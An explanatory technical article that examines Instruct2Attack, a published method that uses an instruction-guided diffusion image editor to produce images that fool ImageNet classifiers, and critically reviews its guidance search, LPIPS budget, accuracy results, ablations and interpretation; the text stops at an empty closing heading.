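# Text-guided and instruction-guided image editing as an attack on image classifiers

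## How does a text-guided image editor work, and when has it fooled a classifier?

An image classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "red fox" or "school bus". A text-guided editor is a generative model that changes an image according to a few words from the user. Researchers combine the two to find the classifier's mistakes. They take a photograph that the classifier labels correctly, ask the editor for a change that should leave the main object unchanged, such as different weather, another background or the look of an old print, and check whether the classifier still gives the same label. *Instruct2Attack* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023), the best-known attack of this kind, also steers the editor itself towards images that the classifier would get wrong.

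### What counts as fooling the classifier

Suppose the photograph shows a red fox on a lawn, and the instruction is "make it in snow". The editor may cover the lawn with snow and leave the fox as it was, and the classifier may now answer "timber wolf". The animal is still clearly a red fox, so this is a valid failure of the classifier. But the editor may also whiten the fur. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train most classifiers of this kind, has separate categories for the red fox and the Arctic fox, and a person who saw only the edited picture might well say "Arctic fox". The edit has then changed the correct label, so a classifier that answers "Arctic fox" is right, though a script that compares its answer with the original label will count an error. Finally, the editor may distort the fox until it is unrecognizable. The classifier's answer to a spoiled image like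 that is weak evidence of how it handles photographs.

Write x for the original photograph, y for its label, x' for the edited image and f for the classifier. Liu and colleagues state the attacker's goal as f(x') ≠ y, and the attack success rate, the usual headline figure in this literature, counts exactly that. A valid failure needs more. Let h(x') stand for the true label, meaning the label that competent people would give the image as it now looks. Then x' is a valid failure if

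```
f(x') ≠ y    while    h(x') = y
```

and x' also looks plausible. (For the edit to explain the mistake, the classifier must have been right to begin with: f(x) = y.) A program can compute f in a fraction of a second. Finding h takes people, or some stand-in for people, and they may disagree when the list of labels includes several kinds of fox. Plausibility depends on the request too, since a pencil drawing is a fine answer to "make it a sketch painting" and a poor one to "make it in snow".

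Older attacks on classifiers mostly avoid the question of h. They add noise to the pixels and keep it within a tight bound. Liu and colleagues gave the noise attacks in their comparison a bound of 4/255, so no colour value of any pixel may move by more than four steps on a scale of 255. People can hardly see a change of that size, so researchers can safely assume that the label survives, and they don't check. But Liu and colleagues point out that such noise is unlikely to occur in natural images, which makes it hard to interpret why the classifier fails. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models*, similarly argue that bounded noise is fragile and rarely occurs in the real world, whereas a change of colour or texture could occur there.

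Adding snow to a photo of a lawn changes most of the lawn's pixel values by far more than four steps. An attacker who edits by text can therefore produce misclassified images that look like something a camera might record, but loses the limit on pixel changes that kept the correct label the same.

### Latent diffusion

Liu and colleagues used a latent diffusion model as the editor in their attack. An encoder first compresses the image into a smaller array of numbers, called the latent. In their set-up, a photograph of 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each (196,608 numbers) becomes a latent of 32 × 32 × 4 (4,096 numbers), a 48-fold reduction. A decoder turns latents back into pixels.

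Between encoder and decoder sits a network that removes noise. To train it, one takes the latent z of a real image and mixes it with random Gaussian noise w:

```
z_t = √ᾱ_t · z + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · w
```

Here t indexes the noise level, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 (almost all image) to nearly 0 (almost all noise) as t grows. The network is trained to predict w from z_t and t by minimising the squared error. To make an image, one reverses the noising process by starting from pure noise, using the network to predict the noise, subtracting part of that prediction, and repeating. Liu and colleagues use 20 steps in their experiments. The decoder then turns the final latent into pixels.

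A text encoder turns the words of the prompt into a list of vectors, called the text embedding. At every step, the denoising network uses these vectors through cross-attention layers, in which each position in the latent draws more on some word vectors than on others.

An editor of this kind generates the whole picture again, fox included, rather than painting snow over the existing lawn. It uses the original as a guide, and how closely the new fox resembles the old one depends on how strong that guide is.

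### InstructPix2Pix

The original photograph can guide the denoising in several ways. In *InstructPix2Pix*, Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) trained a network to take the photograph and a written command as separate inputs. The survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) calls this the first study to train a model to edit images from human instructions.

Training an editor to follow instructions requires examples that each contain an image before the edit, the instruction, and the image after the edit. Nobody had a large collection of these, so Brooks and colleagues made one. They took 700 image captions and wrote an instruction and a new caption for each by hand. For example, they paired the caption "girl with horse at sunset" with the instruction "change the background to a city". They then fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on these 700 examples and used it to write instructions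 and new captions for many more, which gave them 454,445 examples.

Brooks and colleagues then needed a pair of pictures for each pair of captions. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, can draw both captions, but it may produce two entirely different pictures even when the captions are nearly identical. They therefore used Prompt-to-Prompt, which preserves the layout by reusing the attention weights from the first picture during part of the denoising of the second. The right amount of reuse depends on the edit, since replacing an object requires less reuse than changing the light. So they generated 100 pairs of pictures per pair of captions, each reusing the weights for a randomly chosen 10% to 90% of the steps, and kept at most four. They selected these with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The two images had to have a similarity of at least 0.75, each had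 to match its caption with a score of at least 0.2, and the change between the images had to point in the same direction as the change between the captions, also with a score of at least 0.2.

None of these filters tests whether the main object keeps its category, and some of the training edits are meant to change it. One of the paper's examples starts with a girl riding a horse and uses the instruction "have her ride a dragon". An editor trained this way has learned to follow the instruction while keeping the picture broadly similar, which doesn't ensure that a red fox will still be a red fox after the edit.

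The network takes the encoded photograph as extra input channels next to the noisy latent, and the instruction through the route that Stable Diffusion used for captions. During training Brooks and colleagues blanked out the photograph in 5% of examples, the instruction in another 5%, and both in a further 5%. The network can therefore predict noise with or without either input, and the guidance formula exploits this. With c_I for the image, c_T for the text and ∅ for a blank, the prediction used at each step is

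```
ẽ(z_t, c_I, c_T) =  e(z_t, ∅, ∅)
                  + s_I · [ e(z_t, c_I, ∅)   − e(z_t, ∅, ∅) ]
                  + s_T · [ e(z_t, c_I, c_T) − e(z_t, c_I, ∅) ]
```

The top line is the network's prediction with neither the photograph nor the instruction, which on its own would lead to an arbitrary plausible picture. The bracket after s_I is the change in the prediction when the network is given the photograph, and the image scale s_I multiplies that change. The bracket after s_T is the further change when the instruction is added, and the text scale s_T multiplies it. If both scales equal 1, everything cancels except e(z_t, c_I, c_T), the network's ordinary prediction with both inputs. Brooks and colleagues got their best results with s_I between 1 and 1.5 and s_T between 5 and 10, so in normal use the editor amplifies the instruction's effect several times over.

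The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The probability of a latent z given both inputs is proportional to

```
P(z) · P(c_I | z) · P(c_T | c_I, z)
```

and a diffusion model in effect estimates the gradient of the logarithm of such a probability. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of three terms, one for each line of the guidance formula. Roughly, P(z) asks whether this is a believable picture, P(c_I | z) whether it fits the photograph, and P(c_T | c_I, z) whether the change fits the instruction. There is no term for the label.

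A higher s_T gives a stronger edit, while a higher s_I keeps more of the original layout, and Brooks and colleagues adjusted both by hand for each example they show. The edit also depends on the random starting noise, so different noise gives a different edit of the same photograph. The failures they list include changes far beyond the request and edits that spread beyond the object named in the instruction. Either failure could turn the red fox white. Some unrequested changes are right, though. When they added boats to a landscape, the editor also added wind ripples to the water, and when they added a skyline, it also added the reflection in the lake.

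### Captions and masks

InstructPix2Pix is an instruction-guided editor, which takes a command such as "make it in snow", while a caption-guided editor takes a description of the finished picture, such as "a red fox standing in snow". Ma, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing*, point out that captions burden users, who have to describe the picture's content when they want only one change. But naming the object in the caption helps an attacker, because the word "fox" steers the edited image towards the original label.

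A caption-guided editor usually starts from an ordinary text-to-image model and needs a way to preserve the photograph. The simplest method, SDEdit, adds a moderate amount of noise to the image and then denoises it under the new caption. Adding less noise preserves more of the photograph but limits how much the edit can change. Brooks and colleagues found that SDEdit works reasonably well for changes of style but struggles to preserve identity when the change is large. A more careful method, inversion, works out which starting noise would have produced the photograph, then denoises from there with the new caption. Attention control, as in Prompt-to-Prompt, can keep the layout fixed during denoising. *DirectEdit* (2026) presents a more accurate inversion method for newer models and tests it on PIE-Bench, a set of 700 images, with separate scores for structure, background and agreement with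 the caption.

In masked inpainting, the user marks a region, and the editor fills only that region to match a caption. If the user masks the lawn around a fox to add snow, the pixels showing the fox don't change. This protects the label about as well as any editor can, but it makes the image somewhat less plausible, because the snow stops at the fox's outline and the fox keeps its summer light and dry fur. *ConserveEdit* (2026) gives the example of a lamp, which can't be replaced properly without also changing its shadow and reflection, so a mask of the object is not an exact boundary for the edit.

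### What an attacker can search over

An attacker tries many variations of an edit, such as adding snow, and keeps one that the classifier gets wrong, whereas an ordinary user accepts whatever picture the editor produces. The attacker can introduce the variation at four places in the editor.

| What the search changes | What the attacker ends up with | Can a person read it off as a sentence? |
|---|---|---|
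| The words | Another instruction or caption, such as "make it snow at dusk" | Yes |
| The text embedding | A list of vectors that may lie between or beyond those of real sentences | Usually not, since most such lists correspond to no words |
| The guidance | New weights for the image and text terms, for the whole latent or entry by entry | Only in part: the instruction stays as written, but the new weights have no wording |
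| The latent | A different array of numbers for the editor to denoise or decode | No |

Instruct2Attack searches over the guidance, with a separate weight for each entry of the latent.

Readability matters because other people can test a claim written in words. If the claim is "This classifier fails on foxes in snow at dusk", they can take or find photos of such scenes and check. A latent that fools the classifier yields one image and no obvious next case. But words are harder to search over because they are discrete. The embedding, the guidance and the latent are all continuous, so an attacker who has the classifier's parameters can compute which direction to change them in.

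Wang and colleagues show how far a search can go with no text at all. They add noise to a photograph, then adjust the noisy latent, or the weights of the diffusion model, so as to minimise

```
λ · LPIPS(x, x') − KL( f(x), f(x') )
```

where f here stands for the classifier's scores over all labels. The first term keeps the two images similar, and the second, with its minus sign, drives the scores apart. On 500 face photographs and a classifier that tells 307 people apart, adjusting the latent alone gave an attack success rate of 100% when the attackers had the classifier's parameters. When they had to work through a different classifier instead, the rate fell to 59% and the images got much worse: their FID, a measure of how far a set of images departs statistically from real ones (lower is better), rose from 38 to 115. Even the 100% only counts changed answers. If the face has drifted far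 enough, a friend would no longer recognise the person either, and the classifier would be right to change its mind.

### LPIPS, and two controls

LPIPS, the term that keeps the images similar in that search, measures the distance between two images by the features that a neural network computes from them. In the form that Liu and colleagues use, with φ for the feature network (AlexNet, an early image classifier),

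```
LPIPS(x, x') = ‖ φ(x) − φ(x') ‖₂
```

LPIPS follows human judgements of similarity better than pixel-by-pixel measures do, so attackers like to use it in place of the old bound on noise. But it cannot serve the same purpose. Liu and colleagues report an average LPIPS of 0.29 between photographs and ordinary, unattacked edits of them, so any limit that allows ordinary edits must be about that loose. LPIPS applied to the whole image also gives a single number that doesn't show where the change occurred. A new background behind an untouched fox can score as a large change, while a small alteration to the muzzle and ears that makes it another species can score as a small one. *GIE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for editors, instead uses object masks to measure similarity only in the areas the edit should have left alone.

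One of two controls that help identify the source of the errors is a plain edit, made by the same editor with the same text but no search against the classifier. It shows how much the edit alone lowers accuracy. Liu and colleagues ran this control on 500 images with the prompt "make it in snow". The accuracy of ResNet-18, a small and old network, fell from 69.6% on the original photographs to 64.0%, and that of the larger ResNet-50 fell from 77.4% to 71.6%. The two versions of ConvNeXt, which did best on the original photographs, fell from 84.2% to 81.0% and from 84.0% to 81.4%. Swin-L, a much larger and newer model, was the only one of the six classifiers whose accuracy did not fall. It scored 82.4% on both sets, although it may have misclassified some images only before the edit and others only after it.

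The other control is the pass-through, which encodes the image and decodes it again with no change requested. The 48-fold compression may remove some fine texture, and that alone could make a classifier fail if it relies on the texture of fur. Denoising can introduce errors too, so a stricter version also runs the denoising steps with a blank instruction. Liu and colleagues' table of plain edits has no pass-through row. The 5.6 points that ResNet-18 lost, a net 28 images out of 500, might therefore come from the snow, the editor's artefacts, or foxes that are no longer red.

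### Editors of 2025 and 2026

InstructPix2Pix is now an old editor. The survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) covers two measures of an editor, how well it follows the instruction and how well it preserves everything else, and newer models do better on both. In *EdiVal-Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared sixteen editors on 572 real photographs with three successive edits each, in a table they have since extended to models of early 2026. To measure preservation, they use the features of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, to compare the background and any objects not mentioned in the instructions with the same regions of the original. A score of 100 would mean identical features.

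| Editor | Maker | Instruction followed, first edit (%) | Preservation, first edit | Preservation, after three edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | UC Berkeley | 37.4 | 76.9 | 60.3 |
| GPT-Image-1 | OpenAI | 73.1 | 81.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | Alibaba | 72.9 | 84.2 | 78.0 |
| Seedream 4.0 | ByteDance | 75.9 | 92.5 | 85.9 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Google | 73.9 | 93.5 | 88.6 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | OpenAI | 75.2 | 94.5 | 88.5 |
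| FLUX.1-Kontext-dev | Black Forest Labs | 60.0 | 95.3 | 90.2 |

A high preservation score does not necessarily mean good editing, because an editor that did nothing would score 100. FLUX.1-Kontext-dev has the best preservation of all sixteen editors but follows noticeably fewer instructions than the other current models in the table. InstructPix2Pix comes last on both measures, so more thorough editing does not explain its poor preservation.

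Later work also shows progress in preserving the source image, but editors still make unintended changes. *MIEScore* (2026) names GPT-Image-2, Nano-Banana-Pro and Wan2.7-Image as the most stable at keeping important attributes of the source while making the requested change. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) first identifies the region the instruction concerns, which reduces the unintended changes that Qwen-Image-Edit makes. Long chains of edits are still a problem. In *ACEdit* (2026), an automatic judge scored preservation after ten consecutive edits at 3.03 out of 5 for the base model and 3.85 for the paper's improved method.

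It is less clear how much of this carries over to attacks on classifiers. A similarity of 94 is an average over features, so it doesn't measure how many edited images of red foxes still show a red fox. Chen and colleagues also leave style changes out of their benchmark because styles are hard to define. When an instruction replaces the background, they stop scoring the background and add a request to keep the foreground objects unchanged. The benchmark therefore doesn't cover "Make it a vintage photo", and it mostly doesn't cover "Make it in snow" either, since snow may properly settle on the fox. Still, Liu and colleagues ran their attack with the released weights of InstructPix2Pix, which had the lowest preservation score of the sixteen editors, and some of the strangeness in their images may come from that editor.

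## How does Instruct2Attack work, and which part of it fools the classifier?

Liu and colleagues kept the instruction and the released weights of InstructPix2Pix fixed, and let the attacker adjust only how strongly the photograph and the instruction steer each part of the picture. The attacker uses the classifier's parameters to search for settings that produce a wrong answer, which makes this a white-box attack. The classifier that then led the RobustBench leaderboard for ImageNet got 4.98% of images right under this attack. On undefended classifiers, though, the same edits reduce accuracy only slightly without the search, so the requested snow or darkness can't explain most of the effect by itself.

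### The search over guidance

In InstructPix2Pix's guidance formula, s_I scales the photograph's term and s_T the instruction's. Liu and colleagues also multiply each term by an array of the same size as the latent:

```
ẽ(z_t, c_I, c_T) =  e(z_t, ∅, ∅)
                  + s_I · α ⊙ [ e(z_t, c_I, ∅)   − e(z_t, ∅, ∅) ]
                  + s_T · β ⊙ [ e(z_t, c_I, c_T) − e(z_t, c_I, ∅) ]
```

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The arrays α (unrelated to the ᾱ_t of the noise schedule) and β each have 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 entries between 0 and 1, so the attacker sets 8,192 numbers and uses the same ones at all 20 denoising steps.

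When every entry of α and β equals 1, the formula is the ordinary one and the output is the plain edit. The attacker can only reduce guidance from there. An α close to 0 removes most of the photograph's direct influence on that entry of the latent, and a β close to 0 does the same for the instruction. The attacker can therefore add snow in one corner and not in another, or keep the lawn close to the photograph while letting the fox's muzzle change. The control is fairly coarse, since one position in the latent corresponds to a patch of roughly 8 × 8 pixels.

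Take a single entry at a single step. Suppose the network predicts 0.20 with neither input, 0.30 with the photograph, and 0.35 with the photograph and the instruction. Liu and colleagues set s_I = 1.5 and s_T = 7.5, so the plain edit uses

```
0.20 + 1.5 · (0.30 − 0.20) + 7.5 · (0.35 − 0.30)
  = 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.375 = 0.725
```

If the attacker has set α = 0.4 and β = 0.6 at this entry, the prediction becomes

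```
0.20 + 0.4 · 0.15 + 0.6 · 0.375
  = 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.225 = 0.485
```

The sampler now removes a different amount of noise at this entry, so the next step starts from a slightly different latent. The change also spreads to neighbouring entries, because each prediction depends on more than its own entry. After 20 steps, thousands of small adjustments can add up to a visibly different picture.

To choose α and β, the attacker maximises

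```
L = −log p_y(x')  −  λ · max( 0, LPIPS(x, x') − γ )
```

where p_y(x') is the probability that the classifier gives to the original label, γ = 0.3 is the LPIPS budget and λ = 100 sets the penalty for exceeding it. The first part grows as the classifier loses confidence in the original label. The second part is zero while the edited image stays within the budget and rises steeply beyond it. At an LPIPS of 0.35, for example, the penalty is 100 × 0.05 = 5, which cancels the whole gain from pushing p_y from 100% down to about 0.7%. Staying inside the budget is therefore nearly always the better choice. When Liu and colleagues lowered λ to 10, 28.8% of the attacks broke the budget, and at 100 none did.

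The search starts with all entries at 1. In each round, the program generates the whole image, decodes it and computes, for every entry of α and β, whether a higher or a lower value would increase L. It then moves each entry by 0.1 in the better direction and cuts off anything outside the range from 0 to 1:

```
α ← clip( α + 0.1 · sign(∂L/∂α), 0, 1 )      (and likewise for β)
```

The search uses only the sign of the gradient, so every entry moves in steps through eleven values from 0 to 1. The starting noise stays the same throughout. The search stops when the classifier gives a wrong answer and the image is within the budget, or after 200 rounds. The attack takes a lot of computation. With three predictions at each of 20 steps, a full 200 rounds requires 12,000 predictions for one image, and the gradient must also be computed back through all of the steps.

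If the final image still exceeds the LPIPS limit, a repair step follows. It keeps α and β fixed, sets s_T to 0 and raises s_I from 1.5 in steps of 0.2, to at most 10, until the image is within the limit. It then runs ten steps of binary search for the largest s_T between 0 and 20 that keeps the image within the limit. The repair doesn't use the classifier, so a repaired image may no longer fool it. The repair may also leave s_T so low that hardly any snow remains.

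### Where the instructions come from

Each image gets five instructions. Four are the same for every image: "make it in snow", "make it at night", "make it a sketch painting" and "make it a vintage photo". GPT-4 writes the fifth, using the image's category and a caption from BLIP-2, an image-captioning model. For a panda looking at the camera, it wrote "Add bamboo in background", and for two white dogs in a yellow tub, "Fill the tub with water".

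Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 fifty handwritten examples and six guidelines, most of them meant to keep the label correct or the scene plausible. GPT-4 must not turn a beer glass into a wine glass, recolour a green mamba (a snake that is always green), paint the rock under an orangutan green, or move an indoor scene outdoors. It must also keep the edits simple and follow the category rather than the caption when the two conflict, because captions can be wrong. The handwritten examples include a cockroach captioned as a spider and a syringe captioned as a toothbrush.

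The guidelines hold only loosely. One of the fifty examples moves a bug on the hood of a car to Mars, which is not a plausible scene. The four fixed instructions skip the filter, so they can lead to scenes that GPT-4 would have had to refuse, such as a snowy version of a shower curtain, which is an ImageNet category. More importantly, GPT-4 sees neither the photograph nor the result. Even when its instruction is harmless, the edited picture depends on InstructPix2Pix and on a search that rewards any departure from the original label. Liu and colleagues did not have people check what the results showed.

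### Accuracy under attack

The main experiment uses 5,000 ImageNet photographs and six classifiers: two ResNets, two ConvNeXts and two Swin Transformers. Liu and colleagues attacked each classifier both without defences and with one or more defences.

One defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the classifier during training, typically with small pixel noise, and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images. This somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary photographs. The largest ConvNeXt, for example, classifies 83.62% correctly without adversarial training and 78.02% with one version of it. The other defence, DiffPure, cleans the incoming image without changing the classifier. It adds enough random noise to mask a small perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove both.

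The table averages Liu and colleagues' results over the classifiers in each group. AutoAttack is a standard ensemble of noise attacks. StAdv warps the image by shifting pixels slightly. LPA, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, also adds noise, but it limits the LPIPS distance from the original image instead of the change to each pixel.

| Average accuracy (%) | No attack | AutoAttack | StAdv | LPA | Instruct2Attack |
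|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended (6 classifiers) | 80.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Adversarially trained (10) | 69.7 | 46.0 | 43.1 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| Behind DiffPure (6) | 75.0 | 74.3 | 65.5 | 73.0 | 50.2 |

Instruct2Attack is the weakest of the four attacks in the table against undefended classifiers, although it still leaves them with very little accuracy. It looks much stronger against adversarially trained classifiers. The leaderboard's top model, a Swin-L, kept 59.56% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 4.98% under Instruct2Attack. Liu and colleagues interpret such results as evidence of new vulnerabilities.

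But AutoAttack had to stay within the noise bound of 4/255, while Instruct2Attack could change the image as much as an ordinary edit does. We shouldn't expect a classifier that learned to resist faint noise to resist such an edit as well. StAdv and the other baselines each had their own limits, so the ranking reflects both the strength of each method and how much it was allowed to change the image.

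LPA is the exception. In their supplement, Liu and colleagues gave it the same LPIPS budget of 0.3, and it beat Instruct2Attack on all 16 classifiers without DiffPure, reducing the adversarially trained Swin-L to 1.40% accuracy. Instruct2Attack's 4.98% therefore reflects the looseness of the budget more than the use of language. Noise within an LPIPS of 0.3 can fool every one of these classifiers without an edit instruction or an image editor. The budget also can't explain why Instruct2Attack's images look natural, since LPA's noise satisfies it equally well, so the naturalness must come from the diffusion model.

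DiffPure reverses the order of the two attacks, making Instruct2Attack the stronger one. It removes almost all of LPA's noise, and average accuracy returns to 73.0%, two points below the accuracy without any attack. Against Instruct2Attack, average accuracy returns only to 50.2%. On Swin-L defended by DiffPure, accuracy is 55.18% under Instruct2Attack and 73.56% under the strongest original baseline, which overlays artificial fog.

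In those tests the attacker ignored the cleaning step. Liu and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker that accounts for it. DiffPure is random and hard to differentiate, so this attacker averages the gradient over several random runs and approximates the part that is hard to compute. This takes a lot of computation, and they limited the test to 200 images, 50 rounds and the single instruction "make it in snow". Accuracy behind DiffPure fell to 7.0% for ResNet-18, 9.0% for ResNet-50 and 20.5% for Swin-B. With the same number of rounds, LPA reduced accuracy to 34.0%, 46.0% and 62.5%, respectively.

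Results were similar on 3,650 images from Places365, a collection of photographs labelled with 365 kinds of scene. Without a defence, accuracy fell from a little over 50% to below 1% for all three classifiers. With DiffPure as a defence, it fell to between 26.68% and 30.71%, compared with 36.26% to 40.31% under StAdv. These figures are harder to interpret than those for ImageNet because the label describes the whole scene rather than one object in it, so an edit could change the correct label. "Snowfield" and "creek" are both labels, and the instructions Liu and colleagues show for this dataset include "make it in snow" and "Add a stream".

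### Taking the attack apart

In their most informative experiment, an ablation, Liu and colleagues switched off parts of the attack. The starting point is the set of plain snow edits, which covered 500 images and six undefended classifiers.

| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ConvNeXt-L | Swin-B | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 69.6 | 77.4 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 81.6 | 82.4 |
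| Plain edit | 64.0 | 71.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 79.8 | 82.4 |
| Search over β only (instruction) | 24.8 | 30.4 | 50.0 | 51.6 | 48.0 | 54.2 |
| Search over α only (photograph) | 19.0 | 25.4 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 32.6 | 36.0 |
| Search over both | 2.0 | 2.0 | 11.2 | 13.4 | 10.0 | 8.8 |

The search lowers accuracy by a further 62.0 points on ResNet-18 and 73.6 on Swin-L, beyond the drop caused by adding snow. Averaged over the six classifiers, the plain edit lowers accuracy by 3.2 points and the search by 68.8.

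When the attack searches over β alone, the photograph keeps its full influence everywhere, and the attacker only decides where and how strongly the instruction applies. This lowers Swin-L's accuracy to 54.2%, but the resulting snow scene is strange, with the instruction at full strength in one spot and off in the next, depending on what confuses the classifier. Searching over α alone lowers accuracy further on every classifier. α scales the photograph's term, which ties the new fox to the old one, so the attack gains most by weakening the part of the guidance that protects the label. The accuracy figures don't show whether the edited image is still clearly a fox, with some misleading texture, or has turned into something else.

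Varying the LPIPS budget gives another clue. For ResNet-18 the results were:

| LPIPS budget γ | Accuracy under attack (%) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.6 | 34.71 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 44.03 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 56.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 73.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 80.83 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 82.28 |

A larger budget makes the attack stronger but the images worse. Liu and colleagues write that FID is lower at larger budgets, but their reported figures rise, as expected when image quality falls. They chose a budget of 0.3 as a compromise and note that the edit itself can fail at high budgets.

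A small change chosen by the search lowers accuracy far more than the full snow scene does without a search. In the row for 0.1, the attack leaves ResNet-18 with only 15.6% accuracy, while the full snow scene without a search leaves 64.0%. The average plain edit uses nearly all of a 0.3 budget, so an attack limited to 0.1 usually has no room for the full scene.

The choice of instruction matters little. Averaged over all 22 combinations of classifier and defence, accuracy under attack was:

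| Instruction | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| "make it in snow" | 17.64 |
| Written by GPT-4 for the image | 17.59 |
| "make it at night" | 17.45 |
| "make it a sketch painting" | 16.40 |
| "make it a vintage photo" | 15.41 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the attack is not sensitive to the prompt, which they present as a practical strength. This helps an attacker, but it is a problem for someone who wants to learn what the classifier gets wrong. If snow, night and a faded print all lead to nearly the same error rate, the instruction doesn't identify the cause of the errors.

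The most effective instruction varies with the classifier and the defense. The two style instructions work best on the undefended ConvNeXts and Swins, where they leave about 6% accuracy, compared with 9% to 12% for the other three. GPT-4's instructions do worst on the undefended ResNets, leaving 3.26% and 5.08% accuracy where the fixed instructions leave less than 2%. When DiffPure defends the four larger classifiers, GPT-4's instructions are the most effective of the five. All of these differences are much smaller than the difference between searching and not searching.

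Liu and colleagues don't report two easy controls that would have helped here. One is to run the same search with a blank instruction. If accuracy fell as far as before, the words would not be contributing to the attack. The other is to turn the guidance down at randomly chosen entries, by the same amount on average as the attack does. This would separate the harm of a carefully chosen pattern from the harm of a loosely guided editor.

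### Are rare scenes the cause?

Liu and colleagues explain the failures differently, using the idea of an image manifold. Most arrays of pixel values look like television static. The ones that could be photographs form a thin sheet, the manifold, inside the space of all arrays. Noise attacks produce images off the manifold, which is why one can dismiss their results as artificial. Liu and colleagues argue that Instruct2Attack's images stay on the manifold because a diffusion model generates them. They cite earlier work holding that an error on the manifold is an ordinary generalization error, the kind a classifier makes on a new photograph. From this they conclude that the failures reflect biases in the training data, where combinations such as an object in snow or at night are less common.

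The last step, that the classifier fails because snowy scenes are rare in its training data, is the weakest. If that were the cause, the plain edit should produce many of these failures, but it lowers accuracy by only 3.2 points. Rare scenes should also fool the classifier more often than common ones, but GPT-4 was told to keep its scenes natural, and its instructions work about as well as "make it in snow". A panda in front of bamboo, for example, is probably the most common kind of panda photograph.

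A weaker version of the explanation is still possible. An unfamiliar setting may make the classifier less confident without changing its answer, so that the search needs to make only a small further change. The tables measure the classifier only by top-1 accuracy, which wouldn't show this loss of confidence. The poor performance of GPT-4's instructions on the two undefended ResNets fits this version, but the lack of a similar gap on the ConvNeXts and Swins doesn't. Counting the rounds the search needs with each instruction, or comparing the classifier's confidence before and after a plain edit, would test it directly.

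There is also reason to doubt that the images lie on the manifold. A diffusion model approximately follows the gradient of a log probability, so denoising moves towards likely images. This remains roughly true when a whole term is multiplied by one number, such as s_I, which only gives that term more weight. But when every entry is multiplied by a different number, the result is generally no longer the gradient of any function, so the process isn't guaranteed to end in a likely image. The denoiser still pushes towards likely images at every step, and the published examples look much more natural than those of the noise attacks, but a search over 8,192 numbers could easily find cases where that push isn't enough.

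Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, describe a difficulty with attacks that optimise through a whole chain of denoising steps. The classifier and the generator are both neural networks, and the gradient runs through both, so it is hard to tell whether the search has found an image that fools the classifier or an input that makes the generator malfunction. Their discussion isn't specifically about Instruct2Attack, but Instruct2Attack's gradient also runs through all 20 of its denoising steps.

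The usual workaround is to alter the noisy image between steps without sending the gradient through the generator. This protects the generator, but the search then has only a poor estimate of how a change now will affect the final image. As a compromise, Hu and colleagues propose jumping ahead at each step to a rough version of the finished image, using one to four large denoising steps, and computing the gradient on that. They also run an unattacked copy alongside and keep the attacked image within a fixed distance of it.

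### What transfer and purification can tell

Liu and colleagues' better evidence for a real weakness in the classifiers is that the images also fool classifiers the attacker never used and remain partly effective after DiffPure. We would not expect either result if the images only exploited an accidental quirk of one network.

Instruct2Attack's transfer results are strongest among adversarially trained classifiers. Images made to fool one of them reduce the others' average accuracy to 39.90%, compared with 60.75% for StAdv and 54.81% for LPA. Among undefended classifiers, StAdv does slightly better, reducing accuracy to 54.71% compared with Instruct2Attack's 57.15%. Liu and colleagues highlight a black-box success rate of 82.58%, because images made against Swin-L reduce ResNet-18's accuracy to 17.42%. They give this example after comparing adversarially trained models, and the ResNet-18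 in that group classifies only 52.92% of the original photographs correctly. If that is the model they mean, it would have made more than half of those errors without an attack.

Instruct2Attack lowers the average accuracy of undefended classifiers from 80.0% to 6.5%, a loss of 73.6 points, when each is tested on images made to attack it. The loss is about two-thirds smaller when the images are tested on a different undefended classifier (22.9 points) or passed through DiffPure before being tested on the same one (24.8 points).

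Part of this fragility comes from the early stop. The search ends on the first image that crosses the classifier's boundary, so a slight disturbance may push the image back, and a longer search might have produced images that transfer better. Still, if an edit had plainly turned a fox into a wolf, the image would still show a wolf after cleaning, and any other good classifier would label it as one. When a second classifier still outputs "red fox", the picture probably still shows a red fox. This evidence suggests that most of the images that fool an undefended classifier have kept their label, and that their effect depends on details that matter to that one classifier at the point where the search stopped. It also counts against the idea that snow or night confuses the classifier, since cleaning doesn't remove them.

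Transfer and DiffPure results can't explain the remaining third. An image may appear to fool six classifiers and survive purification because all six share a blind spot, or because the edit turned the red fox into an Arctic fox, in which case all six are right and only the original label is wrong. The adaptive attack's success against DiffPure is ambiguous in the same way, since the search may have found a more robust weakness or changed the animal more thoroughly.

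Liu and colleagues also note the odd result that adversarially trained classifiers do slightly worse against Instruct2Attack than undefended ones. ConvNeXt-L's accuracy falls to 4.95% with the training and 9.32% without it. They suggest this is because adversarial training harms performance on natural images, and Instruct2Attack's images are natural. The lower accuracy on ordinary photographs supports this, but the difference is only 5.6 points and doesn't account for the whole gap. Under attack, ConvNeXt-L keeps 6% of its correct answers with the training and 11% without it. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 is an exception, scoring 2.52% compared with 2.11% for the undefended version. Another possible cause is that adversarial training tends to smooth a classifier's gradients, which would make any gradient-based search easier. But LPA also follows gradients and is slightly less effective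 against the adversarially trained models, so smoother gradients can't fully explain the result either.

### Later attacks of the same family

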